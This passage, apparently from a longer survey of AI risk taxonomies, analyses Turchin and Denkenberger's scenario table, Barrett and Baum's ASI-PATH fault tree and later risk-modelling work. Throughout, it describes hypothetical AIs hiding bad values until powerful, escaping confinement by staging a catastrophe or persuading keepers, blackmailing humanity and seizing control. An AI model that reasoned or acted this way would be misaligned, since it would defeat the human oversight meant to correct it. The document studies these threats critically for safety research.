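Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that accidents rarely have one cause. Regulators, managers, programmers and operators may all have failed, as at Chernobyl. But they maintain that most accidents have a main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate there. Their example of the Uber crash shows how hard it can be to choose one. They first use it to illustrate an error by the operator, in this case the driver, but later write that the clear remedy is to improve the software's ability to recognise pedestrians, which implies that the programmers were at fault. Both faults belong in the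 human error column.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates some of what this axis combines. The paper lists the scheme beside Yampolskiy's as an earlier attempt to organise AI risks by dimensions, then proposes seven dimensions. Four of them cover whether anyone intended the harm, whether the AI caused it by succeeding or by failing, whether people or AI acted, and whether one agent was involved or several. Turchin and Denkenberger's columns mix these distinctions. Error and terror differ in intent, whereas bugs and misalignment differ in whether the AI is failing at its task or succeeding at the wrong one. Two companies that race to release a faulty AI would therefore fit under "rational" risk-taking, bugs and many agents. Chin's scheme classifies the same case separately on each dimension, though no single dimension shows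 a government whom to watch.

### What the table contains

Turchin and Denkenberger arrange their ten columns in five groups. The version below shows only the groups and shortens the wording, but keeps every entry. Semicolons separate entries in the same group.

| Level | Human agency | AI's agency | AI and human | Many agents | No agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI (now) | Infrastructure accident; dangerous biotechnology; decisive strategic advantage | – | – | Unemployment | Help with other weapons of mass destruction |
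| Robotic brains | Wrong command to a robot army; drone swarms; untested AI adopted early | Self-improving ransomware | – | Economy that does not need people | Super-addictive drug; other risks uncontrolled |
| Human-level AI | – | – | – | Robots replace people | Simulations without feelings replace people |
| Treacherous turn | – | – | AI kills for world domination; doomsday blackmail | – | – |
| Jailed AI | – | – | AI stages a catastrophe to escape | – | – |
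| Hidden AI | – | – | AI uses human atoms as material | – | – |
| Singleton | – | AI halts | Paperclip maximizer; smile maximizer; evil AI | Cold war between two AIs | AI that ignores people |
| Galactic AI | – | Philosophical problems | – | Attack by alien AI | – |

The full table has entries in 26 of its 80 cells. Turchin and Denkenberger do not explain the 54 blanks, but their caption describes the entries as "iconic examples", so a blank probably means they had no well-known example, not that the combination is impossible.

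A few combinations do make little sense. If an AI can be misaligned only once it has final goals and a model of itself, the misalignment columns should be blank for a chess program. The blanks under human agency are harder to justify. All six entries for human error, terror and "rational" risk-taking are in the two rows for narrow AI, which seems to imply that people stop mattering once AI reaches human level. But Turchin and Denkenberger expect human creators to help a seed AI through its first improvements, when a company owner who puts profit first could be especially dangerous.

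Turchin and Denkenberger describe scenarios in their text that would fill other blanks in the table. Bugs left by the first programmers do no damage until the AI is very advanced, which is human error at the singleton level, where the table is blank. They also expect wars between AIs that are still rising to power, but the many-agents column is blank from the treacherous turn to the hidden AI. The blanks therefore don't show where precautions are unnecessary.

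Some of the filled cells are also puzzling. The cold war between two AIs is in the row for the singleton, which by definition has no rival. The doomsday blackmail is in the column for an AI that serves malevolent people, although the text describes an AI that threatens humanity to gain power for itself. The "self-improving ransomware" would pay people to add to its capabilities, so it only appears to contradict the assumption that narrow AI does not improve itself.

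### Narrow AI: many machines at once

Turchin and Denkenberger's main concern about narrow AI is a computer virus with a little intelligence. It might be better than any person at one or two tasks that help it spread, even though it would not understand the world as people do. The damage would depend on how many machines it affected and how much harm each could do. It would not need to affect many machines if they controlled nuclear weapons, but it would need a huge number if they were ordinary household devices.

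The same virus would therefore be more dangerous later, when there are more robots and computerised equipment for it to infect, so a long delay before superintelligence arrives would make this danger worse. Turchin and Denkenberger think states could build such viruses as weapons, as they did with Stuxnet, a sophisticated cyberwar virus. A weapon meant for one country's infrastructure might accidentally spread to the rest of the world.

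Turchin and Denkenberger accept that a virus confined to one kind of system would not cause extinction. Extinction would require many viruses to strike together, or one virus to affect almost every computer. But if the viruses improved gradually, antivirus companies could keep up and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough or a coordinated surprise attack would leave no time for either.

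The weakest step in the argument is from computer failure to the end of humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that food production, heating and medicine increasingly depend on computers, and that facilities such as nuclear power stations become dangerous without constant maintenance. They compare civilization to a large organism, in which a very small intervention can kill every cell. But a cell cannot survive outside the body, while people lived without these systems for most of their history. The argument makes the collapse of civilization believable, which is enough for their definition, but extinction would require something more.

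Nuclear early-warning systems are a more concrete case. Leaders have only minutes to decide on a launch, so planners make most of the decisions in advance and automate much of the rest. Computer mistakes have caused several false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, intervened quickly and helped prevent one of them from leading to war. Turchin and Denkenberger worry about an AI that plans nuclear strategy and chooses a pre-emptive strike or a doomsday weapon as the way to "win". Such an AI could do this without being deeply misaligned, because its owners asked it to win.

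### Young AI: little time and crude methods

*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger's chapter in a book edited by Yampolskiy, lists the enemies that could still stop a young AI: its owners, who might switch it off; nation states; other teams building AIs; and any rival AIs that already exist. By one of the chapter's estimates, the next AI project might be only about seven days behind.

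The argument then relies on an idea from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays in existence and has plenty of resources, so AIs with very different final goals would share the intermediate goals of surviving and gaining resources. Turchin and Denkenberger add military power to the list. An AI that wants to make paperclips across the whole Earth and an AI that wants to protect everyone on Earth must both first make sure that nobody can stop them. While young, the two would behave in almost the same way, because neither would have had time to begin on its real goal.

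Lack of time would also affect the choice of methods. A simple, brutal plan takes less computation than an elegant one, and a young AI would not have time for a long search. It would also lack the advanced technology that might let it take over without hurting anyone. On this view, an AI only slightly smarter than people could be more likely to kill them than a vastly smarter one. In one of the stranger scenarios, an AI kills people because it understands them poorly and wants a more predictable world.

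Good intentions would not necessarily prevent this. A benevolent AI that expected to bring enormous happiness to billions might calculate that this justified some deaths. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the defence of communism as needing a few victims for a happy future, when there were millions of victims and the future never came. They suggest that such an AI might even threaten humanity with a doomsday weapon, even if it would have to carry out the threat in 99 per cent of cases. The threat has a higher expected value than doing nothing if 0.01 × *G* is greater than 0.99 × *L*, where *G* is the value of winning and *L* is the loss from human extinction. The value of winning must therefore be more than 99 times the loss from extinction. An AI that placed no upper limit on the value of the future could consider winning that valuable, whereas one with a limit might not.

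The argument applies only to AIs with very large goals. Turchin and Denkenberger admit this, but they reply that an AI that doesn't need to dominate the world would have little effect on it and can be ignored. Their reply is hasty, because several of their own narrow AI scenarios involve great damage without any aim of world domination.

Turchin and Denkenberger also think a cooperative AI would improve faster than one that fights its owners. An escaping AI would need to be small, agile and alert to its surroundings, while an AI rewriting itself needs a long period of attention to its own code and may grow larger. A cooperative AI might put off the treacherous turn until it was fully grown. If so, the jailed and hidden stages may never occur, and two of the table's rows describe an unlikely route. The more likely danger would come from the owners. An AI that helps its owners gain power would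 do best with owners who want power, and Turchin and Denkenberger expect these to be armies.

A jailed AI could do harm even through a narrow channel. Turchin and Denkenberger retell a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem in which people ask an oracle AI how to stop population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each is safe alone, but using both activates a dangerous combination of two genes. The AI found the best solution to the problem it was given, without intending to hurt anyone. The people who set the problem made at least as large a mistake as the AI did.

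### War between AIs

The usual expectation in 2018 was that the first self-improving AI would leave all others behind and rule alone. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that this requires the AI to improve very quickly and the next project to be a long way behind. Otherwise, several AIs of similar power will exist at once. They may share the world peacefully or fight until one of them, or a small group, controls it.

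People could die in such a war without being anyone's target, just as a nuclear war between two powers would bring fallout and nuclear winter to countries that took no part. They could also become hostages. If one AI cares about people and its rival does not, the rival can threaten to kill everyone unless the first AI gives way. The threat works only because the first AI cares about people, so that concern puts them in danger from an opponent that would otherwise have had no interest in them.

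Two benevolent AIs might also fight, for example if one cared only about humans and the other about every living thing on Earth, or if one respected people's freedom to choose and the other wanted to build a paradise for them even against their will. Turchin and Denkenberger think people would probably be fine under either AI in the first pair, but might not be during a war between them.

In their chapter on military AI, Turchin and Denkenberger take seriously other writers' reply that intelligent machines would negotiate. If two AIs had identical goals, one could switch itself off and lose nothing. If their goals were merely compatible, they could merge. Researchers at MIRI had suggested that AIs could prove their intentions by showing each other their source code, but code can be faked. A single AI that suspected a lie would have a reason to arm itself, and then the others would have to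 do the same. This might lead to a cold war that none of them wanted, with weapons far more destructive than today's and a constant risk of an accident.

Much depends on whether an AI could verify what another AI is really running. Turchin and Denkenberger show that verification could fail, but they have no evidence about how likely that is, and machines might turn out to be much better than governments at inspecting each other. Their prediction that many AIs would tend to form two camps has even weaker support. It rests on examples such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and they concede that even the Cold War had more than two independent players.

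### A benevolent AI with the wrong goal

The makers of an AI might want it to increase human happiness and tell it to measure its success by the number of smiles. It could then score very well by covering the universe with printed smiley faces, and people would be an obstacle. This "smile maximizer", from Yudkowsky, is the standard example of a well-meant goal that goes wrong, though it is almost too easy to fix, because nobody who had heard the story would choose smiles as the measure.

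Turchin and Denkenberger give several examples that are harder to foresee. An AI might let a tiny chance of an enormous outcome dominate its decisions, and kill everyone to rule out a small probability of infinite suffering. It might come to believe in an afterlife and send people to paradise early. In this second case the AI's goal has not changed, and its makers may have tested that goal thoroughly, but only alongside different beliefs about the world. An AI might also misunderstand whom the word "human" covers. If it included unborn people or extraterrestrials, it could decide that the people now alive were a threat to the rest.

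Yudkowsky had proposed avoiding such mistakes through coherent extrapolated volition. Instead of obeying commands, the AI would work out what people would want if they had more time and intelligence, and then do that. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that this extrapolation can fail too. If the AI looked for the values that most cultures share, it might settle on those of early tribes, including a pleasure in fighting. If it judged by the most popular television series of 2016, it might build a world like *Game of Thrones*. If it extrapolated in another direction, it might reach the values of only one group, or no stable answer.

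Other errors would be hard to notice even afterwards. An AI might make people calmer, happier and more alike, but remove their capacity for love or creativity in the process, and the altered people would have no complaints. It might also copy everyone into a computer without realising that the copies felt nothing. That world would look like a success from outside, because the copies would seem cheerful and say they were enjoying themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger consider this risk low in the related case of human-made uploads, because many philosophers deny that such unfeeling copies are possible.

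### A ruling AI that stops

The last group of scenarios begins after an AI has taken over the world. If the AI stopped working, everything it controlled would stop too, which might include power supplies, medical implants and the defences against other AIs. But some of its robots might carry on without supervision, and military ones could start wars. The danger would grow with the AI's success, because people would depend on it more.

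Some of the causes are technical. The number of internal states a program can have grows so fast with its complexity that nobody, including the AI, could test them all. Each time an AI rewrites itself it may introduce new bugs, and it may have to restart for the changes to take effect. A flipped bit could damage the description of its goal, as in Yampolskiy's cosmic ray example. Parts of the AI could also turn against the whole. This happened on a small scale in Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules, when a rule that copied itself brought the system down. In an AI spread across a galaxy, distant parts might rebel long before an order from the centre could reach them.

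An AI might create the same trouble by testing its successors. It would build an improved copy, try it out and shut it down if it failed. But the copy would be more intelligent and might resist, so the AI would face the problem that its human makers had faced with it.

Turchin and Denkenberger call this group of dangers the "AI halting problem", after a result by the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Turchin and Denkenberger overstate this result when they take it to mean that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. For many particular programs one can prove the answer, and engineers can write programs for which the proof is easy. An extremely complex AI may well be unpredictable, but that does not follow from Turing's theorem.

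The more unusual causes are philosophical. An AI might reason that no observation can prove a goal right, conclude that its own goals are arbitrary, and stop. It might calculate that the universe contains infinite value whatever it does, so no action makes a difference. It might suspect that it lives in a simulation and try to please the simulation's owners. It might also come to doubt that it exists, an idea Turchin had already included in *A Map* (2015), his chart of AI failures.

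Turchin and Denkenberger call such ideas "philosophical landmines" and cite a 2013 post by Wei Dai, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*. Wei Dai observes there that philosophers have fully solved almost none of their significant problems. If that is right, the makers of an AI could not simply give it the agreed answers.

But an agent can act without answering this question. Many people believe that nobody can derive values from facts, and they still pursue goals. An AI would halt over the question only if its design required it to justify its goals before acting on them. Turchin and Denkenberger partly recognise this when they write that the problem is especially likely in an AI that can modify its own goals. They judge late-stage halting to be improbable overall, but they included it because they thought other researchers had overlooked it.

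### No single solution

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single measure could deal with all these dangers. The scenarios support this because they go wrong at different points. Perfect alignment would stop the paperclip maximizer, but it would not stop a state from using an obedient AI as a weapon, or two benevolent AIs from fighting. A ban on AI would prevent the last two, but people would then face other global risks without AI's help. The number of scenarios alone would not prove the conclusion, because one precaution can block many of them, as Carlson found when the same safeguards kept recurring across Yampolskiy's pathways.

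The closest Turchin and Denkenberger come to a general remedy is the "AI Nanny", AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for a limited superintelligence that would monitor the world and restrain more dangerous technologies. They see some merit in it, but warn that it could easily become an oppressive global dictatorship and that such a tightly organised society might collapse completely.

Turchin and Denkenberger are most worried about the early levels. They think people who feared job losses and people who feared superintelligence had both neglected intelligent viruses and young AI, although these would arrive first. Alignment work would not help much against the viruses, because they would do what their human makers wanted.

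Turchin and Denkenberger hoped for an exhaustive taxonomy, but their published list has gaps. They deliberately left out certain narrow AI scenarios because describing them might give terrorists ideas, and they expected that some of the most serious risks were ones nobody had yet imagined. The deliberate omissions make the list least complete for narrow AI, the level at which they thought people had the least time to prepare.

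## Barrett and Baum's scheme: failures that must combine

Most entries in Yampolskiy's table, and in Turchin and Denkenberger's, describe a single thing going wrong. Barrett and Baum start with the disaster and work backwards to everything that would have to go wrong first. Giving an AI a bad goal, for example, need not end in catastrophe, because the AI may never become powerful, its makers may contain it, or it may correct the goal itself. Their Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model (ASI-PATH) has six conditions that must all hold before a superintelligence causes a global catastrophe, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe.

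### How the diagrams work

An analyst builds a fault tree downwards from the unwanted event, looking for the causes of each cause until further detail would not help. In the earlier example of the burning house, two minimal combinations of failures, which engineers call minimal cut sets, produce the unwanted event: a candle falls and nobody puts out the fire, or a wire overheats and nobody puts out the fire. "Nobody puts out the fire" appears in both, so a sprinkler protects against both kinds of fire, while better wiring protects against only one.

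The analyst can see this without knowing any probabilities. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a fault tree as a qualitative model that analysts can, and often do, quantify. It warns that a tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic.

Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the method in a 1962 safety study of the launch controls for Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written soon afterwards, told the missile's contractors how to use fault trees to calculate the probability of an inadvertent launch. In Boeing's example, this could happen in three ways. A fault could start the launch sequence from the beginning. Random failures could open the silo and ignite the first stage without the sequence. Or a fault could start the sequence partway through, after random failures had completed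 the earlier steps. An OR joins the three routes, and the last one contains an AND. Boeing wanted each branch to continue down to failures whose probability engineers could readily substantiate, and the engineers had tables of failure rates for electronic parts.

The method later spread to nuclear power, aerospace, and chemical and pharmaceutical engineering, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale attempt to use the method to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Critics soon attacked the study's assumptions and calculations. Barrett and Baum had also used the method, with a colleague in 2013, to study how the United States and Russia might inadvertently start a nuclear war.

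ASI-PATH combines the fault tree with an influence diagram, which shows how decisions change the chances of events. Barrett and Baum include five decisions: setting up review boards for risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up with AI, confining the AI, and having some AIs restrain others. They draw a separate arrow from a decision to each event it affects, because the same measure may affect some events more than others. A review board might be able to stop a large project to imitate the brain but have little effect on an AI that emerged from the existing internet.

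### The six conditions

The top of the tree has two halves joined by an AND. The AI must gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity and then act unsafely. Each half requires three conditions.

For the AI to gain the advantage:

- A takeoff that leads to superintelligence is possible.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.

For it then to act unsafely:

- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
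- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

People have no control over the first condition, because it depends on what physics and human ability allow. Writers disagreed about the fifth. Some expected sufficiently intelligent minds to become altruistic and cooperative, while Omohundro argued that an AI with a goal as simple as playing good chess might hoard the world's resources to play better. The last condition may add very little. Deterrence means convincing the AI that an action is against its own interest. Bostrom argued that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, and it is hard to see what anyone could threaten it with.

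### Creating a seed AI and failing to contain it

A seed AI could have a new design or be an emulation, a computer copy of a whole human brain. The new designs Barrett and Baum list include an AI at about the human level in all respects and a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research. They also list neuromorphic AI, which imitates only part of the brain.

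Any one of these routes is enough to produce a seed AI. Emulation requires scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a digital description of its neurons, and running that description on a computer. If scanning proved impossible, that route would close but the others would stay open. Blocking one route to a seed AI therefore achieves much less than blocking one of the six main conditions.

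The date a seed AI is built also matters, and it affects two of the other conditions in opposite ways. An early seed AI would run on slower hardware, which might make its takeoff slower and easier to contain. But its makers would have had less time to work out how to give it safe goals.

Containment can work at two points. Limits on takeoff would stop an AI from improving itself to superintelligence. These limits can fail in a hard or a soft takeoff, because the AI acquires more hardware, faster hardware or better software. If the AI becomes superintelligent, other measures might still keep it from gaining control of the world. Containment fails at this point if the developers use no such measures, or if the AI gets around them, perhaps by persuading the people in charge of it. Developers might be unable to use the measures, expect them not to work, or want the AI to take control.

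Barrett and Baum describe the relation between these two barriers inconsistently. They write that containment fails if the takeoff limits fail "or" if the later containment fails, then restate the point with "and". "And" must be correct, because a superintelligence that stayed confined would not have gained control of anything. If each barrier had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing (an invented figure), both would fail 25 per cent of the time, but at least one would fail 75 per cent of the time.

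### Thirty ways to fail at making goals safe

The most detailed part of the tree covers human attempts to give the AI safe goals, which Barrett and Baum divide into three lines of work. In the first, researchers prove mathematically, before launch, that their safety measures are correct, for instance that the AI's goals will stay the same as it rewrites itself. Even a proof would not guarantee safety, and waiting for one could delay the launch. In the second, which requires a soft takeoff, trainers work without a proof and use reward and punishment to steer the AI's goals during takeoff, somewhat as parents raise a child. The third covers any other approach.

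All three lines must fail for human attempts as a whole to fail, since success in one would be enough. Each line can fail in any of five ways:

| Type of failure | What happens | Nearest cause in Yampolskiy's table |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | Nobody tries this approach | No clear equivalent |
| Theory | The idea is flawed, so that a goal chosen as safe is not | By mistake |
| Implementation | A coding error or hardware glitch spoils a sound idea | By mistake, or environment |
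| Adversary | A rogue team member, rival project, misguided governing body or another AI interferes | On purpose, in most cases |
| Other | Anything else | Any |

Each type of failure can occur before or during takeoff. Three lines of work, five types of failure and two periods give 30 nodes at the bottom of this part of the tree. Barrett and Baum connect the decision to encourage safety research to each node separately. For example, it might be fairly easy to persuade developers to attempt a proof before takeoff, but once takeoff begins there might be no time to repair a bad theory.

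Yampolskiy's "by mistake" covers errors in both theory and implementation, which Barrett and Baum separate. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of error need different remedies. Code review can catch a wrong sign, but it won't catch a bad goal that was programmed correctly. However, Barrett and Baum group coding errors with hardware glitches, such as those caused by cosmic rays, while Yampolskiy keeps the two apart.

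"Adversary" also covers more than malicious actors, since a misguided governing body may mean well and a competing team may only want to win. "No attempt" has no obvious place in Yampolskiy's table because it can happen without anyone doing anything. It could be called a mistake, but some developers might deliberately decide that safety work was not worth the delay.

The two schemes differ most over changes an AI makes to itself. Yampolskiy treats these as a source of danger and gives them their own column. ASI-PATH also includes goals that become unsafe during self-improvement, but one of its six conditions for catastrophe is that the AI does not make its own goals safe. A change the AI makes to itself could therefore prevent the catastrophe.

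### Multiplying and adding up the chances

The probabilities in this part are invented to show the arithmetic. If several conditions must all hold and are independent, meaning that none makes another more or less likely, their probabilities multiply. With six conditions at 0.5 each, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. At 0.9 each, it is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Someone fairly confident of each condition should therefore be much less confident that all six hold.

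This can make a long list of conditions misleadingly reassuring. If an analyst merged the six conditions into three and still gave each one 0.5, the result would be 12.5 per cent, although nothing about the world had changed. A merged condition should get a lower probability than each of the conditions it contains, but people guessing may not adjust for this.

When any one of several failures is enough, each additional one raises the overall probability of failure. Suppose that one line of safety work can fail in five independent ways, each with a probability of 0.1. The chance that it fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Removing one of the five ways would reduce this only to about 34 per cent, whereas halving the probability of one of the six main conditions would halve the chance of catastrophe. The value of a precaution therefore depends on where in the tree it acts as well as on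 how well it works.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if the conditions are not independent. NASA illustrates this with three identical components, such as valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If an accident requires all three to fail, and they fail independently, its chance is one in a billion. If 1 per cent of failures come from a shared cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing defect, the chance rises to about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times greater.

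In ASI-PATH, many possible causes could contribute to more than one failure. A developer in a hurry might neglect both containment and safe goals, and a hard takeoff would undermine both containment and training. The way people create the seed AI also affects how hard it is to make its goals safe, because a neuromorphic AI might think in some ways like a person but lack human motivations.

Suppose, for example, that there are two equally likely worlds. Each of the six conditions has a probability of 0.9 in the unfavourable world and 0.1 in the favourable one. Averaged over the two worlds, each condition still has a probability of 0.5, as in the first example. But the chance of catastrophe is about 27 per cent instead of 1.6 per cent, because the conditions tend to occur together in the unfavourable world.

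The probability that all the conditions hold is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Analysts therefore have to estimate how likely containment is to fail in a world where someone has already built a seed AI, rather than how likely it is to fail in general.

### What the model leaves open

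The original paper contains no probabilities. Each condition in the tree either holds or does not, because Barrett and Baum thought that estimating probabilities rigorously would need much more research. The tree can therefore show which combinations of failures would be disastrous, but not whether any of them is likely.

ASI-PATH covers only AI that improves itself. A simpler tree in Barrett and Baum's (2017) companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, also includes the possibility that people build a superintelligence directly.

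Many branches of ASI-PATH end in catch-all nodes, including "other seed AI", "other novel design" and "other failure". These nodes make the model formally complete, since they cover anything the authors overlooked, but nobody can gather evidence about the probability of an unspecified event. Boeing's contractors, by contrast, could end their analysis at parts with known failure rates.

Barrett and Baum labelled two gates "AND/OR?" because they did not know which type to use. Both are in a second version of the branch on safe goals, organised by safety measure rather than by type of failure. Developers might build four kinds of measure into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and anything else. The gate is an AND if any one measure is enough for safety, since all four must then fail, and an OR if all four are necessary, since one failure is then enough. If each measure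 had an independent 0.3 probability of failing (an invented figure), the probability that safety fails would be about 0.8 per cent with an AND and about 76 per cent with an OR, so finding out which gate is right matters more than any plausible refinement of the 0.3.

The other uncertain gate concerns whether developers need measures both before and during takeoff, or only one of the two. The 30-node version settles this question, however, because it joins failure before takeoff and failure during takeoff with an ordinary OR. Taken literally, this means that a line of work fails if nobody attempts it during takeoff, even if a proof completed before launch had already made the AI safe. Marking the gates as uncertain was sensible because it directed later researchers to the question that most needed an answer. Barrett and Baum suggested that analysts could give each combination of gates its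 own probability.

### Putting numbers on a disagreement

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) tried out some numbers in ASI-PATH and used it to compare the views of Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who proposed the AI Nanny. They identified three disagreements between the two men and matched each to one of the six conditions.

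The first disagreement was about deception. Bostrom feared a treacherous turn, in which an AI hides its bad values until it is too powerful to stop. Goertzel expected an AI with bad values to reveal them before it learned to lie convincingly, which Baum and colleagues named the "sordid stumble". This affects containment, because people who notice bad values early can stop the AI while it is still weak. The second disagreement was over how hard it is to give an AI human values, which Bostrom thought harder than Goertzel did. The third was over whether an AI would keep bad values once it had them. Bostrom expected that it would, since changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve its current ones, whereas Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values.

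Baum and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves, trying to stay faithful to each man's arguments. They also weighted each position by their own estimate of how likely it was to be correct.

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Humans fail to make goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
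| AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Barrett and Baum gave the other three conditions a probability of 1. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe on Bostrom's views and 10 per cent on Goertzel's. The weighted averages of the three rows are 0.51, 0.55 and 0.905, and their product is about 25 per cent.

These figures are not forecasts, and Baum and colleagues attached many caveats to them. They thought 25 per cent was probably too high, possibly by several orders of magnitude, partly because nobody can be certain that people will create a seed AI. Bostrom and Goertzel might also both be wrong. Some of the reasoning behind the weights has dated. Baum and colleagues favoured the sordid stumble partly because the AI of 2017 could recognise faces but was nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies.

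Bostrom's figure is about five times Goertzel's, and the table shows where the gap comes from. Their disagreement over the difficulty of teaching values contributes a factor of 2.25, what the AI does with its values afterwards contributes 1.9, and deception contributes only 1.2. The factor for deception is small because Baum and colleagues assumed that spotting bad values was only one part of containment. A reader who thinks it is the most important part could change that row and see how much the result changes.

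They also used the model to examine how strictly to confine an AI. Strong confinement makes it harder for the AI to gain control, but it may also cut the AI off from the people and data it needs to learn human values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it reduces the chance of failed containment from 0.6 to 0.3 but increases the chance of unsafe goals from 0.5 to 0.9. The product of the two falls only from 0.30 to 0.27. If developers could put a good collection of human decisions and ethical writing inside the confinement, the chance of unsafe goals might rise only to 0.6, and the product would fall to 0.18. Bostrom had favoured an isolated project and Goertzel an open one. In terms of the model, they seem to have been concentrating on different factors in this product.

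### Risk modelling in 2026

AI risk modelling has since become part of regulation. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to model risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on which methods are state of the art. They focused on AI-assisted cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some cases of AI escaping human control.

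They compared two leading proposals. One, by Murray and colleagues in 2025, divides a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps. Experts use test results to estimate how much AI increases the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage, and a computer repeatedly combines the estimates to produce a range of expected harm. The other, by Jackson and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It is meant to show whether a danger has crossed a level at which a government or company should act. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decisions added, so this approach is closely related to half of Barrett and Baum's.

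The experts had not agreed on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or some other diagram suits a given kind of AI risk. Traditional methods work best when engineers can list in advance the ways a system may fail, which is difficult for a general-purpose AI that people use in countless situations. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Because any model covers only some of the possible scenarios, its total may be a lower bound on the risk.

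Most current models still assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider "rarely justified", since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But modelling the connections takes a lot of work. ASI-PATH's six conditions have 15 pairs that might be related, and its 30 nodes on safe goals have 435. A more detailed tree can therefore be less reliable than a simple one if nobody has the data to fill it in.

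Nobody can check the results against past events either, as insurers can with models of flood risk, because the AI catastrophes in question have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by measuring how much an AI helps novice hackers in a controlled trial. They also recommend building several models on different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage but still rank the same precautions in the same order, and that ranking may be all that someone with a limited safety budget needs.

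## Is malice or accident the greater danger?

In Barrett and Baum's tree, an adversary is only one of five things that can make an attempt at AI safety fail. By contrast, Yampolskiy's main argument in his 2015 paper is that the intentional design of evil AI is the most important problem in AI safety. Most safety researchers at the time were working on the danger of poorly designed AI, so he was asking them to change their priorities.

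### The argument for malice

Yampolskiy concludes that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type. He argues that an engineer who makes a mistake usually introduces one flaw or a few, while a designer who wants a dangerous AI can combine every kind of flaw, for example by giving it harmful goals, training it on bad data and making it resist correction. The worst AI that malice can produce is therefore at least as bad as the worst that mistakes can produce.

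He also thinks it is the hardest type to defend against. He expects that once AI is widespread, people will be able to do little about malicious design or the corruption of safe systems. A benevolent singleton might stop anyone from creating malevolent AI, but he thinks this would very likely fail, because the malevolent AI might come first or the singleton might not be powerful enough. He doubts that anyone can do much to prevent malevolent AI until deliberately creating it is a crime.

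Yampolskiy ends his argument by answering critics of AI safety research, who had claimed that the supposed dangers were side effects of particular implementations and might never appear in real systems. He says their objection does not apply to an AI that is dangerous by design. Even someone who thinks a machine could never develop harmful goals by itself can accept that a person might give it some.

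In 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker repeated the argument but changed the 2015 claim that a malicious design "can include" every other type of flaw to the claim that it is "just as likely to include" them. The later claim is harder to believe, because someone building a weapon wants it to work and will try to remove the bugs.

### Who might build such a system

In *Unethical Research* (2016), Pistono and Yampolskiy considered who might want a malevolent AI and what conditions would help those people create one. Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of hundreds of papers on making AI safe but none on how someone might deliberately make it dangerous. They wanted AI researchers to follow computer security researchers, who routinely publish weaknesses so that defenders can prepare. However, they left out any details that might help an attacker.

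Pistono and Yampolskiy list armies, governments, companies seeking a monopoly, criminals, hackers, doomsday cults and people who would do anything for fame among the possible builders of dangerous AI. They also include people who deny that AI is risky and build it without precautions to prove their point, and unethical safety researchers who want to justify their funding. They write that it is important to understand how many such agents there could be and how often they would try, but they estimate neither.

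Pistono and Yampolskiy discuss in detail two conditions that would help a malicious group: a lack of expert oversight, and secrecy. A review board could examine research proposals and stop or slow the dangerous ones. Closed, proprietary software would let the group work unobserved. Pistono and Yampolskiy admit that open software is also dangerous, because people who could not build a powerful AI themselves might be able to convert a safe one into a dangerous one. They did not know how to prevent this.

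Both conditions would make accidents more likely too. Pistono and Yampolskiy introduce them as "design mistakes" that badly informed people might make without malice, and the risk deniers on their list do not intend to hurt anyone. A government could therefore decide whether to set up a review board without knowing whether malice or accident was the greater danger, because the board could help with both.

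### Worst does not mean most important

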